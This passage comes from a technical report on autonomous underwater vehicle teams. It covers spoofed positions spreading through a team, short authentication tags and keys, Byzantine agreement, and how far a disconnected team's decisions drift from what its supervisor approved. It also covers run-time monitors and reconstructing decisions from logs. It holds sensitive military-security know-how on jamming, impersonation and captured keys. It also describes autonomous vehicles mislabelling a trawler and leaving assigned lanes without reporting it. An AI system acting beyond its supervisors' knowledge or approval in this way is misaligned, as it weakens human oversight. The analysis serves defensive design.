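Suppose vehicles A, B, C and D lie on an east–west line. A surfaces, broadcasts a position that is 30 m too far east, and reports a standard deviation of 3 m. The other three have correct position estimates, but each reports a standard deviation of 10 m. B measures its range to A, C to B, and D to C, all with a standard deviation of 1 m. Each vehicle then corrects its position with the Kalman filter described earlier, unless the outlier score exceeds 3.

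| Vehicle | Discrepancy it finds | Outlier score | Error afterwards | Stated standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | none | 30.0 m | 3.0 m |
| B | 30.0 m | 2.9 | 27.3 m | 3.0 m |
| C | 27.3 m | 2.6 | 24.8 m | 3.0 m |
| D | 24.8 m | 2.4 | 22.5 m | 3.0 m |

Every vehicle accepts the measurement, and the error looks less suspicious at each step. B's position estimate, which was correct before the exchange, is now off by nine times its stated standard deviation.

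The four vehicles' errors now differ by at most 7.5 m. If all four vehicles detect the same mine, their reports will be close enough to merge under the 10 m rule used earlier. The supervisor will see one object, confirmed by four vehicles, about 26 m from the real mine.

A fifth vehicle, E, now joins the team, having just taken a correct GPS fix that is good to 3 m. Its measured range to B differs by 27.3 m from the distance between their stated positions, for a score of 6.2, so E rejects the measurement. But neither vehicle can tell from this which of them is wrong, and E would lose a vote four to one.

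The vote is misleading because B, C and D all took their positions from A, so each side has only one source. If four vehicles each had an independent 10% chance of a large error, the chance that all four were wrong would be one in 10,000. If all four positions depend on A, that chance is still 10%.

A team could count sources instead of vehicles if each report listed the vehicles whose data contributed to it. For ten vehicles, the list would need one bit per vehicle and fit in two bytes of a 30-byte message. But after a few hours of sharing, nearly every list would contain nearly every vehicle. Each vehicle would therefore also have to keep an estimate based only on its own sensors, as in Bahr and colleagues' method, so that the team had independent estimates to compare.

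### What an authentication tag costs

A message authentication code, or tag, is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. A receiver with the same key repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the results differ.

Tags can be shorter under water than on land because an adversary can test a guess only by transmitting it. Hamilton and colleagues say that networks on land need tags of more than 96 bits, or 12 bytes. Dini and Lo Duca use 4-byte tags, which have about 4.3 billion possible values. They calculate that trying half of these values at 500 bits a second would take about 25 years. The receivers could raise an alarm long before then because so many messages would fail the check.

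The table applies the same reasoning to the Utah fleet's modems, which send 30 bytes every 4 s.

| Tag | Share of a 30-byte message | Bytes left | Average time to guess it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 byte | 3% | 29 | 8.5 minutes |
| 2 bytes | 7% | 28 | 36 hours |
| 4 bytes | 13% | 26 | 270 years |
| 16 bytes | 53% | 14 | Longer than any mission by a vast margin |

A tag alone doesn't prevent replay, because an adversary can record a message and resend it with its tag still valid. In NATO's trials at the 2021 REPMUS exercise, each encrypted message included two extra bytes for the sender's number and a message counter. These were meant to keep the encryption secure, but a receiver could also use them to reject any message it had already accepted. A timestamp also lets a receiver detect an old message that it missed the first time.

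A 4-byte tag and a 2-byte counter leave 24 bytes for data. The fleet's 28-byte status report would have to shrink by four bytes, which tighter packing could probably achieve. With a 16-byte tag, the report would need two packets, so a round of ten vehicles would take 80 s instead of 40 s. At 70% reception, both packets would arrive only 49% of the time. A 4-byte tag therefore seems sensible for routine reports. An order that permits an irreversible act is rare and should easily fit in 14 bytes, so it can use the 16-byte tag.

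### Adding security to JANUS

A basic JANUS packet has 64 bits, of which 34 are available for data. The most common encryption method, AES, normally works on blocks of 128 bits, so padding would make up 73% of what the vehicle sent. The NATO research group that Hamilton and colleagues describe has worked on three alternatives:

- For longer messages, it used a form of AES that needs no padding, with a 4-byte tag. The team tested this at sea in 2021 on messages of up to 60 bytes.
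- For single packets, two British agencies developed Venilia, which lets a vehicle send one of 256 messages that the users have agreed in advance. The message takes 8 bits, and the other 26 are for addresses and checks. Its encrypted checksum has only 5 bits, so a random packet would pass it about once in 32 attempts, though the addresses would also have to make sense.
- Phorcys replaces the JANUS signal itself. The secret key determines how the signal is spread across frequencies, so it resembles noise to anyone without the key. Hamilton and colleagues say that this provides authentication without adding bytes to the message.

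NATO also has a secret standard, STANAG 1481, for covert communication with submerged vehicles, so the gaps in JANUS don't show that navies' own links are unprotected.

Téglásy, Wengle and colleagues (2022), in *Authentication of Underwater Assets*, use two basic JANUS packets to confirm that a vehicle is friendly:

1. Vehicle A encrypts the time on its clock with a shared key and sends it.
2. Vehicle B decrypts the time. If it is plausible and B hasn't seen it before, B replies with its own encrypted time.
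3. A checks the reply and uses the round trip to estimate the distance between them.
4. Both vehicles calculate a new key for the rest of the conversation from the two times and the old key.

Téglásy and colleagues tested this between two modems in a harbour on the Trondheim fjord. Both modems arrived at the same new key, and the security measures added at most 3 s. The exchange needs both packets to arrive, which would happen 49% of the time if 70% of packets get through, but only 2% of the time if 15% do. The team hadn't yet tested the accuracy of the distance estimate or used moving vehicles, and they say that cryptographers still need to examine their version of the cipher. They leave jamming out of scope.

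### Keys, and what happens when a vehicle is captured

Operators usually load the keys before launch. If every vehicle has the same key, a valid tag proves only that someone with the key sent the message, so an adversary who captures one vehicle could impersonate any of them. Téglásy and colleagues criticise Venilia for this reason.

Giving each pair of vehicles its own key would limit the damage, since a captured vehicle could send false messages only under its own identity. But in a team of five, a broadcast would need a separate 4-byte tag for each of the four receivers, which would take 16 of the 30 bytes.

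As a compromise, Dini and Lo Duca give each node a separate key that it shares with the gateway, plus one group key for broadcasts. If an adversary captures a vehicle, the gateway sends a new group key to all the others. They can check that the new key is genuine by applying a one-way function to it, which should return the previous key, so the message doesn't need an authentication tag.

After a team of five loses one vehicle, sending four 16-byte keys and four acknowledgements would take about 32 s if every message arrived. In larger teams, the number of key messages grows only with the logarithm of the team's size. However, a vehicle that misses the new key can't read later broadcasts until a repeat gets through, which can take minutes on a poor link.

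None of this helps until somebody realises that the adversary has the vehicle. By the US account, the Dive-LD that Iran captured had been disabled long enough before its capture for a team's keys to be changed, if its operators knew it was at risk. No public information indicates whether it carried keys.

Vehicles might also create secret keys at sea from how sound travels between them. Diamant, Casari and Tomasin (2020), in *Topology-based Secret Key Generation for Underwater Acoustic Networks*, propose using the travel times of messages over several routes, which both ends can work out but an eavesdropper elsewhere should find hard to reproduce. NATO's group is studying a similar idea, but its version assumes that the two vehicles have already authenticated each other, so they would need another way to do that.

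### Checking a message against the water

Some checks require no extra bytes. If a vehicle reports a position 300 m from where it was 40 s ago, it would have had to travel at 7.5 m/s, which is nearly three times the X300's top speed. A receiver can also compare the sender's stated position with the travel time of its message.

*Location-based Physical Layer Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Communication Networks* (Aman, Al-Kuwari and Qaraqe, 2023) describes a method that estimates where a message came from using its arrival times at several fixed receivers whose positions are known. The method then tests whether the genuine sender could have been there.

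Sound also reaches a receiver by several paths, and the pattern of echoes depends on where the sender is. *Cooperative Authentication in Underwater Acoustic Sensor Networks* (Diamant, Casari and Tomasin, 2018) describes a method in which several trusted nodes measure features such as the number of echoes, their spread in time and the signal strength. Each node compares these with the features of earlier messages and sends the result to one receiver as a single number. The receiver combines the numbers, giving more weight to nodes that are likely to be reliable, and decides whether to accept the message.

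Diamant and colleagues simulated the method with four trusted nodes and an attacker about 1,500 m from the genuine sender, and it classified 97% of packets correctly. Accuracy fell to 96% when the attacker could imitate the echoes heard by one trusted node, and to 92% when it could imitate those heard by all four, a case the researchers consider unrealistic.

An error rate of 3% would be a nuisance if the receiver automatically discarded every message that failed the check. Ten vehicles that each transmit every 40 s send 900 messages an hour, so if 3% of the genuine ones failed, the team would lose 27 an hour without any attack. A failed check would be more useful as a reason to ask for confirmation. Collecting four numbers in separate 4 s turns would also take 16 s, although the nodes could add them to their regular reports and accept a longer wait.

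The method assumes that senders and receivers stay roughly in place. *Authentication by Location Tracking in Underwater Acoustic Networks* (2024) explains that a moving sender changes the channel and the statistics that receivers rely on. It describes an earlier approach that tracks the sender's position and speed and checks whether each new message fits the predicted movement. A captured vehicle that still follows its expected route would pass all these checks.

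### Reaching agreement with a faulty member

A captured vehicle might tell one teammate that it will inspect contact P and tell another that it won't. Computer scientists call the task of reaching agreement despite such vehicles the Byzantine generals problem. If the vehicles don't sign their messages, a team needs at least 3f + 1 vehicles to tolerate f faulty ones, which means four to tolerate one and seven to tolerate two.

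With four vehicles, one sends a message, the other three repeat what they heard, and each of the three takes the majority version. One decision takes four turns, or 16 s at 4 s each. With seven, the vehicles also have to report what the others repeated, so a decision takes 13 turns, or 52 s. These figures assume that no messages are lost. Digital signatures can reduce the number of vehicles needed, because they let honest vehicles prove that a teammate sent contradictory messages. But a common type of signature takes 64 bytes, more than two full packets. A tag made with a shared key can't replace it, because any member could have made the tag.

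When vehicles share numerical readings, each vehicle can discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. Suppose five vehicles report currents of 0.10, 0.16, 0.17, 0.25 and 2.0 m/s, and the last report is false. The plain average is 0.54 m/s, but the trimmed average is 0.19 m/s. If only one vehicle is faulty, the trimmed average always lies within the range of the honest reports.

This works only if a vehicle receives enough reports to discard some of them. If it needs reports from at least three of its four teammates, it gets them in 65% of rounds when each report has a 70% chance of arriving, but in only about 1% of rounds when that chance is 15%.

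Neither rule would have prevented the false position from spreading. Suppose the team trimmed its five position estimates, which had errors of 30.0, 27.3, 24.8, 22.5 and 0 m. It would discard the two extremes, A's and E's, and average the other three, leaving an error of 24.9 m. The rule tolerates one faulty member, and only A was faulty, but A had already misled three others before the team compared estimates. To prevent this, the team has to compare independent estimates before combining them.

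### What researchers have tested in water

The most direct evidence is for jamming. Dini and Lo Duca cite field tests by Zuba and colleagues, who built a jammer and found that well-timed interference could easily disrupt an underwater network while using little energy.

Diamant and colleagues tested a method for detecting false identities in two sea experiments in Israel, using a second transmitter as the attacker. They recorded the signals and analysed them afterwards, so no team had to decide in real time whether to obey a message. The method distinguished the two senders throughout a 70-minute test, but the difference between them shrank over time. They conclude that the trusted nodes would need to update their reference measurements every few tens of minutes.

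NATO's group recorded Venilia signals at REPMUS in 2021 for later tests of false messages, and used a Wave Glider as a stand-in eavesdropper. The Trondheim test showed that two friendly modems could authenticate each other, but it did not show how the system would perform under attack. Signori's thesis analyses jamming and replay attacks, and proposes a trust score to counter nodes that exploit the network's rules. Such a score has to allow for honest vehicles that seem unreliable because they are in an acoustic shadow.

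These sea tests all took place by 2022, and none tried to make a team of moving vehicles accept a false position, contact or bid. The 2025 La Spezia results don't show whether a team would accept one, because they cover ordinary losses on a link that nobody was trying to disrupt.

*Countermeasures and Security for underwater sensor network systems*, by Kovalenko, Korchak and colleagues, discusses different types of attack on underwater networks. The researchers work at institutes of the Russian Academy of Sciences, so interest in the subject extends beyond NATO. Neither their work nor the others described here documents an operational case in which an adversary misled a team by sound. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a navy would probably keep such an attack secret, and a navy that was misled might not know.

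## How far can the team's decisions move from what a human has seen or approved?

Even if every message is genuine and no adversary interferes, a team that has lost contact can end up doing something its supervisor knows nothing about. No single number can express how far it has moved, because three separate things can change:

- how old and incomplete the supervisor's picture is, measured by the age of the last report that arrived and by how many later decisions are missing from it
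- how far the vehicles' beliefs, meaning the estimates stored in their computers, differ from that picture and from each other
- whether the team's chosen action lies within the approved limits and, if not, how far outside it is.

Each of these gaps can be large while the other two are small.

| Situation | Supervisor's picture | Beliefs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle surveys a planned line in silence and finds nothing | Six hours old | As the supervisor expects | Within limits |
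| Two vehicles inspect an object, and one reports a mine and the other a rock | Under a minute old | Contradictory | Within limits |
| A current carries a vehicle out of its area while the supervisor watches | Seconds old | In agreement | 500 m outside limits |

The third case resembles what happened to the Spray gliders in Monterey Bay, which a current kept pushing out of their area. The people involved all knew this was happening but could not stop it.

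None of the three measures shows whether anyone is right. If the vehicles mistake a trawler for a submarine and report it promptly, the supervisor may well believe them, and then all three gaps will be close to zero.

### An hour without contact

Suppose ten vehicles lose their gateway just after the supervisor has seen a submarine's position. The submarine can travel at 5 m/s, or about 10 knots, and the vehicles at 1.5 m/s. The team completes a round of messages every 40 s.

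| Time without contact | Where the submarine could be | Where a vehicle could be | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Within 3 km (28 km²) | Within 0.9 km (2.5 km²) | 15 |
| 20 minutes | Within 6 km (113 km²) | Within 1.8 km (10 km²) | 30 |
| 1 hour | Within 18 km (1,018 km²) | Within 5.4 km (92 km²) | 90 |

In ninety rounds, the team sends 900 messages. Each vehicle would receive about 570 from its teammates at 70% reception, and about 120 even at 15%. Under ideal conditions, an auction for ten contacts takes at most 400 s, so the team could reassign all its tasks from scratch nine times in that time.

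The team's beliefs and assignments can therefore change much more than its position. A vehicle needs only one message to switch from surveying the seabed to following a target, but it can't get more than 5.4 km from where the supervisor last saw it. The supervisor can learn little about what the ten vehicles are doing from a chart of their positions, even if the chart is still roughly right.

The team's and the supervisor's beliefs can also differ most when the team is working well. If two well-placed vehicles can still hear the submarine, they may know its position to within about 70 m, while the supervisor can only place it within a circle of 1,000 km².

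### One contact, from a faint sound to a pursuit

Suppose a supervisor allows five vehicles to search a 12 km square and follow contacts inside it until 18:00. They may not switch on active sonar without human permission. The link to the supervisor fails at 14:00. Before any evidence comes in, the software gives a new contact a 2% chance of being a submarine. (The figures are invented.)

| Time | What the team does | Chance of a submarine, by its software | What the supervisor has seen |
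|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Searches five lanes | No contact yet | All five positions |
| 14:04 | A detects a faint sound, which multiplies the odds by 5 | 9% | Nothing new |
| 14:06 | B's bearing crosses A's, which multiplies the odds by 8 | 45% | Nothing new |
| 14:10 | C hears the sound too, which multiplies the odds by 4 | 77% | Nothing new |
| 14:14 | After an auction, D and E leave the northern lanes to get better crossing angles | 77% | Nothing new |
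| 14:14–15:00 | All five follow the target south-west at 1 m/s, for 2.8 km | 77% | Nothing new |
| 15:00 | The link returns and one 32-byte track report gets through | 77% | One track, labelled "probable submarine" |

No step in the table breaks the approved limits. But suppose the target is a trawler towing its net slowly. A's and B's detections were good evidence that something was there. The software treated C's detection as evidence of what the target was, but C would have heard a trawler just as easily. C's detection confirmed only that something was there, so the probability should have stayed at 45%.

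At 14:59, the supervisor's picture was an hour old and showed no contact. An update a minute later made it current but included the team's mistake, so the supervisor was now mistaken too.

The track report also doesn't show that D and E left their lanes 46 minutes earlier. A supervisor who assumed they had followed the plan would think each had searched another 4.1 km. If a real submarine then passed through the north of the square, no vehicle would be there to detect it, and the supervisor would have reason to believe the area was clear.

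### Can operators compensate for an old picture?

Experiments suggest that operators can work around short delays if they can predict what the vehicles will do. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people each steered 40 simulated robots around a 100 m square to find 40 targets. They could stop the robots, give them a heading, or make them keep a suitable distance from each other. At least six robots had to detect a target at once for it to count as found, so the operator had to keep the robots together.

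Each person did the task three times: without delay, with a 10 s delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where each robot would be.

| Condition | Targets found | Coverage of the richest areas | Heading commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.86 | 1.47 m²/s | 27.81 |
| 10 s delay each way | 16.71 | 0.98 m²/s | 17.76 |
| Same delay with predictive display | 18.86 | 1.24 m²/s | 18.86 |

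The delay cut the number of targets found by 16% and coverage by a third. Walker and colleagues conclude that the predictive display removed the problem, because results with the display did not differ significantly from results with no delay. The display does seem to have helped, but their conclusion is a little strong for a study of 21 people. Coverage with the display was still 16% lower than with no delay, and they report no direct test of the display against the delay alone.

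The delay's one benefit was that the group stayed better connected, because operators who had to wait gave fewer commands and the robots had more time to agree on a heading. Walker and colleagues call this neglect benevolence, meaning that leaving a swarm alone until it has settled can help. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* that people can learn to time their commands almost as well as possible, and that they do better with a display that shows how close the swarm is to agreement.

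A badly timed command can do harm. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, gives the example of repeated orders to regroup, which may further break up a swarm that has already partly split. A supervisor with outdated information about an underwater team could easily send such an order without knowing that the team had split.

The predictive display probably would not work for an underwater team. It predicted each robot's position up to 20 s ahead, or 10 m of travel, by assuming that the robot would keep its current heading and speed. This is reasonable for robots that keep going until they get an order, but in the trawler example it would have shown D and E still searching their lanes. A useful display would have to predict the team's decisions, which depend on contacts the supervisor hasn't seen and on which messages got through.

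Message delays between vehicles also matter. In his MIT master's thesis, *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments*, Southern (2010) simulated a decentralised team with three network layouts and a range of message delays. He replaced the human operator with a computer model, after checking that its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of an earlier experiment with people. The team still searched for and found targets fairly well as communication got worse, but it became worse at tracking targets and destroying hostile ones as delays grew, especially when fewer vehicles could communicate directly. Southern found no evidence that more frequent replanning by the operator made up for the losses.

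A supervisor who regains contact also needs time to catch up. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, estimated how many simulated aircraft one person can manage. Including the time aircraft spent waiting for the operator cut the estimate by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. In a highly automated system where operators handled only exceptions, loss of awareness still cut it by 36%. These figures don't include link delay, which would presumably lower the estimate further.

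No published sea trial appears to have measured the gap between a team's decisions and what its supervisor knows. The operator experiments described here took place in simulation. Bauer, Schuetz and colleagues study how delay and limited bandwidth affect missions with remotely controlled extra-large underwater vehicles, but they don't study teams that make their own decisions. Barca, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, concludes in a review that human–swarm interaction over poor links needs more research.

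The closest evidence from a sea trial comes from GLINT10, where the operators' screen showed two conflicting paths. The supervisor's picture was therefore wrong, but the trial involved only one vehicle and nobody set out to measure the error. A team trial could measure such errors by recording the operator's screen and comparing it, minute by minute, with the estimates and assignments stored on each vehicle.

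### What each kind of limit bounds

If a supervisor can't keep up with the team, the alternative is to restrict how far it can go without one.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed area and time | Where and when the team acts | What it believes and does inside them |
| Permission that expires | How old an approval can be when the team uses it | Anything that changes before it expires |
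| Action reserved for a human | The action itself | The evidence and decisions that lead up to it |
| Limit on plan changes without a report | How far assignments can move from the supervisor's picture | New beliefs that don't change the plan |
| Verified software that enforces limits | Faults in the planning software | Badly chosen limits and wrong information |

The most familiar limits are fixed areas and times. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes how the US Air Force prepared to test 103 Perdix drones, which fly in formation and choose their own paths. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone and had to learn to think in terms of a bounded area instead ("you need a box"). Ekelhof and Persi Paoli add that such a box may not directly influence what the swarm does inside it.

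Underwater, a vehicle relies on its own position estimate to check whether it is inside the box. An uncorrected current can add 720 m of error to that estimate in an hour, so the vehicle could be well outside the box while its software calculates that it is inside. Moving the programmed boundary in by 720 m on every side would prevent this, but it would leave only 77% of a 12 km square to search.

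Expiring permissions are especially useful against moving targets, because the area where a target could be grows with the square of the time since it was last located. Cutting a permission from an hour to 20 minutes reduces the submarine's possible area from about 1,000 km² to 113 km². The shorter permission doesn't help if the situation changes in the first five minutes, and a team on a poor link will often have to stop because a renewal hasn't arrived.

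A team can also limit how old the supervisor's information gets. *iHERO* (2024) describes robots that explore an unknown area and plan their returns so that the operator's information never gets older than a set limit. In one test with a moving operator, they stayed within the limit throughout, and the operator's information was never more than 146.2 s old. A 20-minute limit would let a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s go only 900 m beyond the reach of its gateway before it had to turn back.

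Requiring human approval for an action gives the human firm control over that action, but not over the choice they are given. In the trawler example, the supervisor might approve a ping at 15:00 based on the track report, and the vehicle would then reveal itself to investigate a fishing boat. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a better arrangement in CODE, an American research programme for cooperating aircraft, in which the supervisor could approve a recommendation, reject it or tell the group to collect more data. The last option would have been valuable in the trawler example because the target's identity was the uncertain part.

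A limit on plan changes would fill a gap left by the other limits. For instance, the team might be allowed to reassign two of its five vehicles, but have to report to the supervisor and receive an acknowledgment before reassigning a third. This would have kept three vehicles in their lanes, but D and E, in the northern lanes, could still have been the two that left.

A distance limit has to count from the last plan the supervisor is known to have received. Suppose a vehicle may move no more than 1 km from its planned position without a report, but the team makes a new plan every ten minutes and the limit counts from the newest one. The vehicle could move 900 m under each plan and, after six plans, be 5.4 km from where the supervisor expects it without breaking the rule. A team that splits could also exceed a limit on reassignments, because two groups that each reassign two vehicles have together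 reassigned four.

### Software that enforces the limits

Limits are more dependable if the planning software can't override them. In run-time assurance, a separate monitor checks the planner's commands and intervenes when one would break a limit. The planner can then be complicated, or even faulty, because safety depends on the simpler monitor.

*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a safety envelope of this kind, meant to keep drones within physical bounds whatever mistakes they make in reasoning or planning. A similar envelope would have kept the five vehicles inside their square but would not have stopped them from following the trawler.

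Checking only the next movement can also miss a problem that builds up slowly. A vehicle might stay within its position and speed limits while following a target inside its square, but use so much battery that it can no longer reach the recovery point. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this in simulated driving. Its monitor checks whether the mission would still be possible after the next step, given the restricted regions, required checkpoints and remaining budget. The experiment compares it with five other set-ups, including ones that check only the safety of the vehicle's movements, over 108 faulty missions each.

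Limits that apply to the whole team, such as a minimum distance between vehicles, are harder to enforce without a central computer. In *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) simulated several spacecraft inspecting an object. They found some scenarios in which decentralised enforcement failed but none in which central enforcement did, and they discuss ways to reduce these failures. A submerged team would usually need decentralised enforcement, and lost messages would presumably make it less reliable.

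"Verified" can mean something narrow. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) includes an underwater vehicle whose Last Response Engine monitors its behaviour and enforces safety limits. A computer-checked proof shows that the model of this engine can never deadlock, or get stuck with no possible next step. This matters because a stuck engine couldn't enforce the limits. But the proof doesn't show that the limits are enough to prevent a collision, or that the vehicle's estimate of its position is correct.

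*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018), a study of uncrewed aircraft, argues that systems often fail because of wrong or incomplete requirements, not coding errors. It proposes monitoring the assumptions behind the mission as well as the limits. For an underwater team, one assumption might be that no fishing boats are in the square. If a vehicle recognised the sound of a boat's engine, it could stop pursuing contacts until a person had looked at the evidence.

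### Does approving the limits approve what happens inside them?

A supervisor who approved the search square never approved the pursuit of that particular trawler. Whether this matters depends on what counts as approval.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that a machine can act on its own within the bounds of a commander's intent. They draw on mission command, the military practice in which a commander states an operation's purpose and desired result and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. They favour delegation because constant human control slows decisions and needs a link that an adversary can break. They also argue that people remain responsible under delegation, because a chain of human decisions leads to every deployment.

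According to *GURU* (2026), one commander in the CODE programme supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. These trials show that a team can continue under delegated authority, but not that the commander would have agreed with each of its decisions.

The argument's main weakness is that mission command was designed for people. Hepworth and colleagues include an earlier assessment of how well its principles apply to machines, in which the answer is "no" for mutual trust and "yes and no" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative. An officer sent to follow submarines who found a trawler would probably realise that the order no longer made sense, but a vehicle would detect this only if its software could tell a trawler from a submarine.

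The opposing view is that people can't approve what they don't know about. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on human–swarm teams in emergencies, argues that meaningful control depends on what operators can see, how a system presents uncertainty, and whether operators can challenge and override it. By that standard, the supervisor had little control between 14:00 and 15:00, and not much more afterwards, since the track report didn't show how weak the identification was.

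Applied strictly, however, this view would rule out useful, harmless work. A vehicle measuring water temperature can be out of contact for hours, during which its supervisor cannot see what it is doing or intervene. Few people would say it was acting without approval.

The two positions are partly compatible. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, cites a list of conditions for meaningful human control that includes precisely defined objectives, targets and restrictions, as well as the ability to monitor a system's reliability. They disagree about what happens when a team has defined objectives, targets and restrictions but its reliability can no longer be monitored.

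It also matters who chose the limits. Verbruggen contrasts two American air-defence systems, Aegis, whose commanders write rules for each mission, and Patriot, whose operators choose from modes programmed in advance. She cites an argument that Aegis therefore reflects the commander's intentions, and Patriot those of its designers and testers. An underwater supervisor who picks "search and follow" from a menu may likewise be approving an engineer's idea of how to follow a contact, including how many vehicles may leave their lanes to do it.

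How much a supervisor is approving depends partly on how the team makes decisions. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli make the qualitative judgement that swarms with a central controller are more predictable, while those that receive a general goal and work out the details among themselves cope better with losses. The second kind suits a poor acoustic link, but it can produce a wider range of outcomes within the same limits, and the supervisor is less likely to have thought of them all.

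A reasonable test is whether the supervisor would accept the action in every situation likely to arise within the limits. Following a contact at a distance passes because it does little harm even if the contact turns out to be a trawler, though the supervisor would want to know about the abandoned lanes. An attack fails because it is acceptable only if the target is a hostile submarine, and restricting the area or setting a deadline cannot guarantee that.

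Suppose the supervisor had instead authorised an attack on any submarine in the square before 18:00. The team's software could have labelled the trawler as a submarine, attacked it within the approved area and time, and recorded that the team had obeyed the order. But the supervisor would have approved an attack only on an actual submarine. Requiring a probability of 95% instead of 77% would help only if the software's probabilities were reliable, and the error over C's detection shows how they can be too high. For an action like this, a person needs to examine the evidence about the particular target as well as approve the limits.

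## Can anyone reconstruct what the team decided and why?

When the link returned at 15:00 in the trawler example, the supervisor received one short track report that contained nothing to explain the team's mistake. An investigator who recovered all five vehicles could trace the mistake if each vehicle had kept the following records.

| Record | What it would settle about the pursuit |
|---|---|
| Sensor data | Whether the sound at 14:04 came from a trawler |
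| Messages sent and received | Which vehicles had C's detection before the auction |
| Beliefs at the moment of decision | How likely each vehicle's software thought a submarine was |
| Options considered | Whether staying in the northern lanes scored almost as well as leaving them |
| Software version and settings | Why C's detection multiplied the odds by 4 |
| Approved limits in force | Whether every vehicle had the same limits as the supervisor |

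Apart from the sensor data, these records take up little space. Ten 32-byte tracks saved every second come to 28 megabytes a day. Raw sonar data takes up far more, so a vehicle may have to keep only what it recorded around the time of contacts and decisions. It would then need to buffer the last few minutes of sonar data, because the software recognises a contact only after the sound has arrived.

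### Why one vehicle's log is not enough

In the earlier auction example, vehicles A and B both set off for contact P because B missed A's bid. A's log would contain both bids, so B would seem to have ignored the result. Only B's log would show that A's message never arrived.

If B sinks, its sensor data, the options it considered and its record of received messages are lost. Its teammates still have some of what it sent. In a team of five with independent losses, 99% of B's broadcasts reach at least one teammate if each teammate receives 70% of them, but only 48% do if each receives 15%. Even a complete set of broadcasts would contain only the few bytes B sent each time.

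Without the wreck, investigators may be unable to establish why even a single vehicle was lost. The British vehicle Autosub2 became trapped under an Antarctic ice shelf. Its beacon gave an exact position, according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The Story of Autosub*, but the team had no chance of recovering it. Strutt's (2006) *Report of the inquiry into the loss of Autosub2 under the Fimbulisen* says that the board of inquiry could not identify the cause. The board judged an abort command and a loss of power equally likely. It put the chance that the fault arose in manufacture or assembly at 52%, in maintenance at 25% and in design at 14%. These figures are expert judgements, which the board might have been able to check against the vehicle's log if it had been recovered.

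The review of *Nereus*, an American deep-sea vehicle lost in 2014, also used a decision tree with assigned probabilities, according to slides from UNOLS (2014), which coordinates US research ships. Writing down the possible explanations this way is useful because, as *Analysis of causation of loss of communication with marine autonomous systems* warns, users may otherwise settle on the first one they consider and leave the real fault uncorrected.

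Crewed ships are better equipped for this. Marine Technology News reports that searchers recovered the voyage recorder of the cargo ship *El Faro* from almost three miles down, with about 26 hours of bridge audio, navigation data and radar images. An underwater vehicle could carry a similar recorder that floats free if the vehicle sinks, though on a covert mission an adversary might find it.

If an adversary captures a vehicle, it also gets the log, and a detailed log would reveal what the sonar can detect and what the team has permission to do. The vehicle can encrypt each entry so that only people ashore can decrypt it, and even its own computer can't read old entries. The vehicle could also send a short fingerprint of its log once an hour, so that investigators can check whether anyone has altered the log if it later resurfaces. Sixteen bytes would be a safer length for the fingerprint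 than four. Four bytes are enough for a message tag but too few here, because an adversary with the log can test billions of altered versions on a computer without transmitting anything.

### Which came first?

Once all the logs are collected, the next step is to merge them by time. Neptus, a program from the Portuguese laboratory LSTS, combines logs from several vehicles with the operator's commands and sorts them by when each entry originated, according to LSTS's *Mission Revision and Analysis*.

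Reconstructing the order of events from timestamps depends on the vehicles' clocks. Lamport's *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978) gives a typical crystal clock an error of about one part in a million, or 0.09 s a day, so two such clocks could be 5 s apart after a month. That rarely matters when events are minutes apart, but a vehicle that restarts with the wrong time can be off by hours. More fundamentally, even perfect timestamps don't show whether a vehicle had received news of an event before it acted.

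Lamport therefore defined "happened before" without using time. Event *a* happened before event *b* if one of these is true:

- both occurred on the same vehicle, and *a* came first
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its arrival
- a chain of such steps leads from *a* to *b*.

If no chain connects two events in either direction, they are concurrent, and neither can have influenced the other.

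Lamport's logical clock is a counter that each vehicle raises at every event and attaches to every message. A vehicle that receives a message raises its own counter above the value in the message, unless it is already higher. An event that happened before another therefore has the lower number. A lower number doesn't prove that an event happened before another, because concurrent events can also have different numbers.

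Vector clocks remove this ambiguity. In the scheme that Fidge, in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, published in 1988, each vehicle keeps one counter for every member of the team. It raises its own counter at each event and sends the whole list with each message. The receiver compares the two lists and keeps the higher value for each member. (Fidge also adds one to the sender's entry on arrival, which the example below leaves out.)

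Suppose that A reports a contact, C recognises it as a fishing boat, and B misses C's report.

| Time | Event | Lamport's clock | Vector clock [A, B, C] |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10:00 | A reports a contact | 1 | [1, 0, 0] |
| 14:10:02 | B receives A's report | 2 | [1, 1, 0] |
| 14:10:02 | C receives A's report | 2 | [1, 0, 1] |
| 14:10:10 | B hears the contact too | 3 | [1, 2, 0] |
| 14:10:40 | C reports "fishing boat" | 3 | [1, 0, 2] |
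| 14:10:42 | A receives C's report | 4 | [2, 0, 2] |
| 14:11:00 | B leaves its lane to follow the contact | 4 | [1, 3, 0] |
| 14:11:20 | A sends a status report | 5 | [3, 0, 2] |
| 14:11:22 | B receives A's status report | 6 | [3, 4, 2] |

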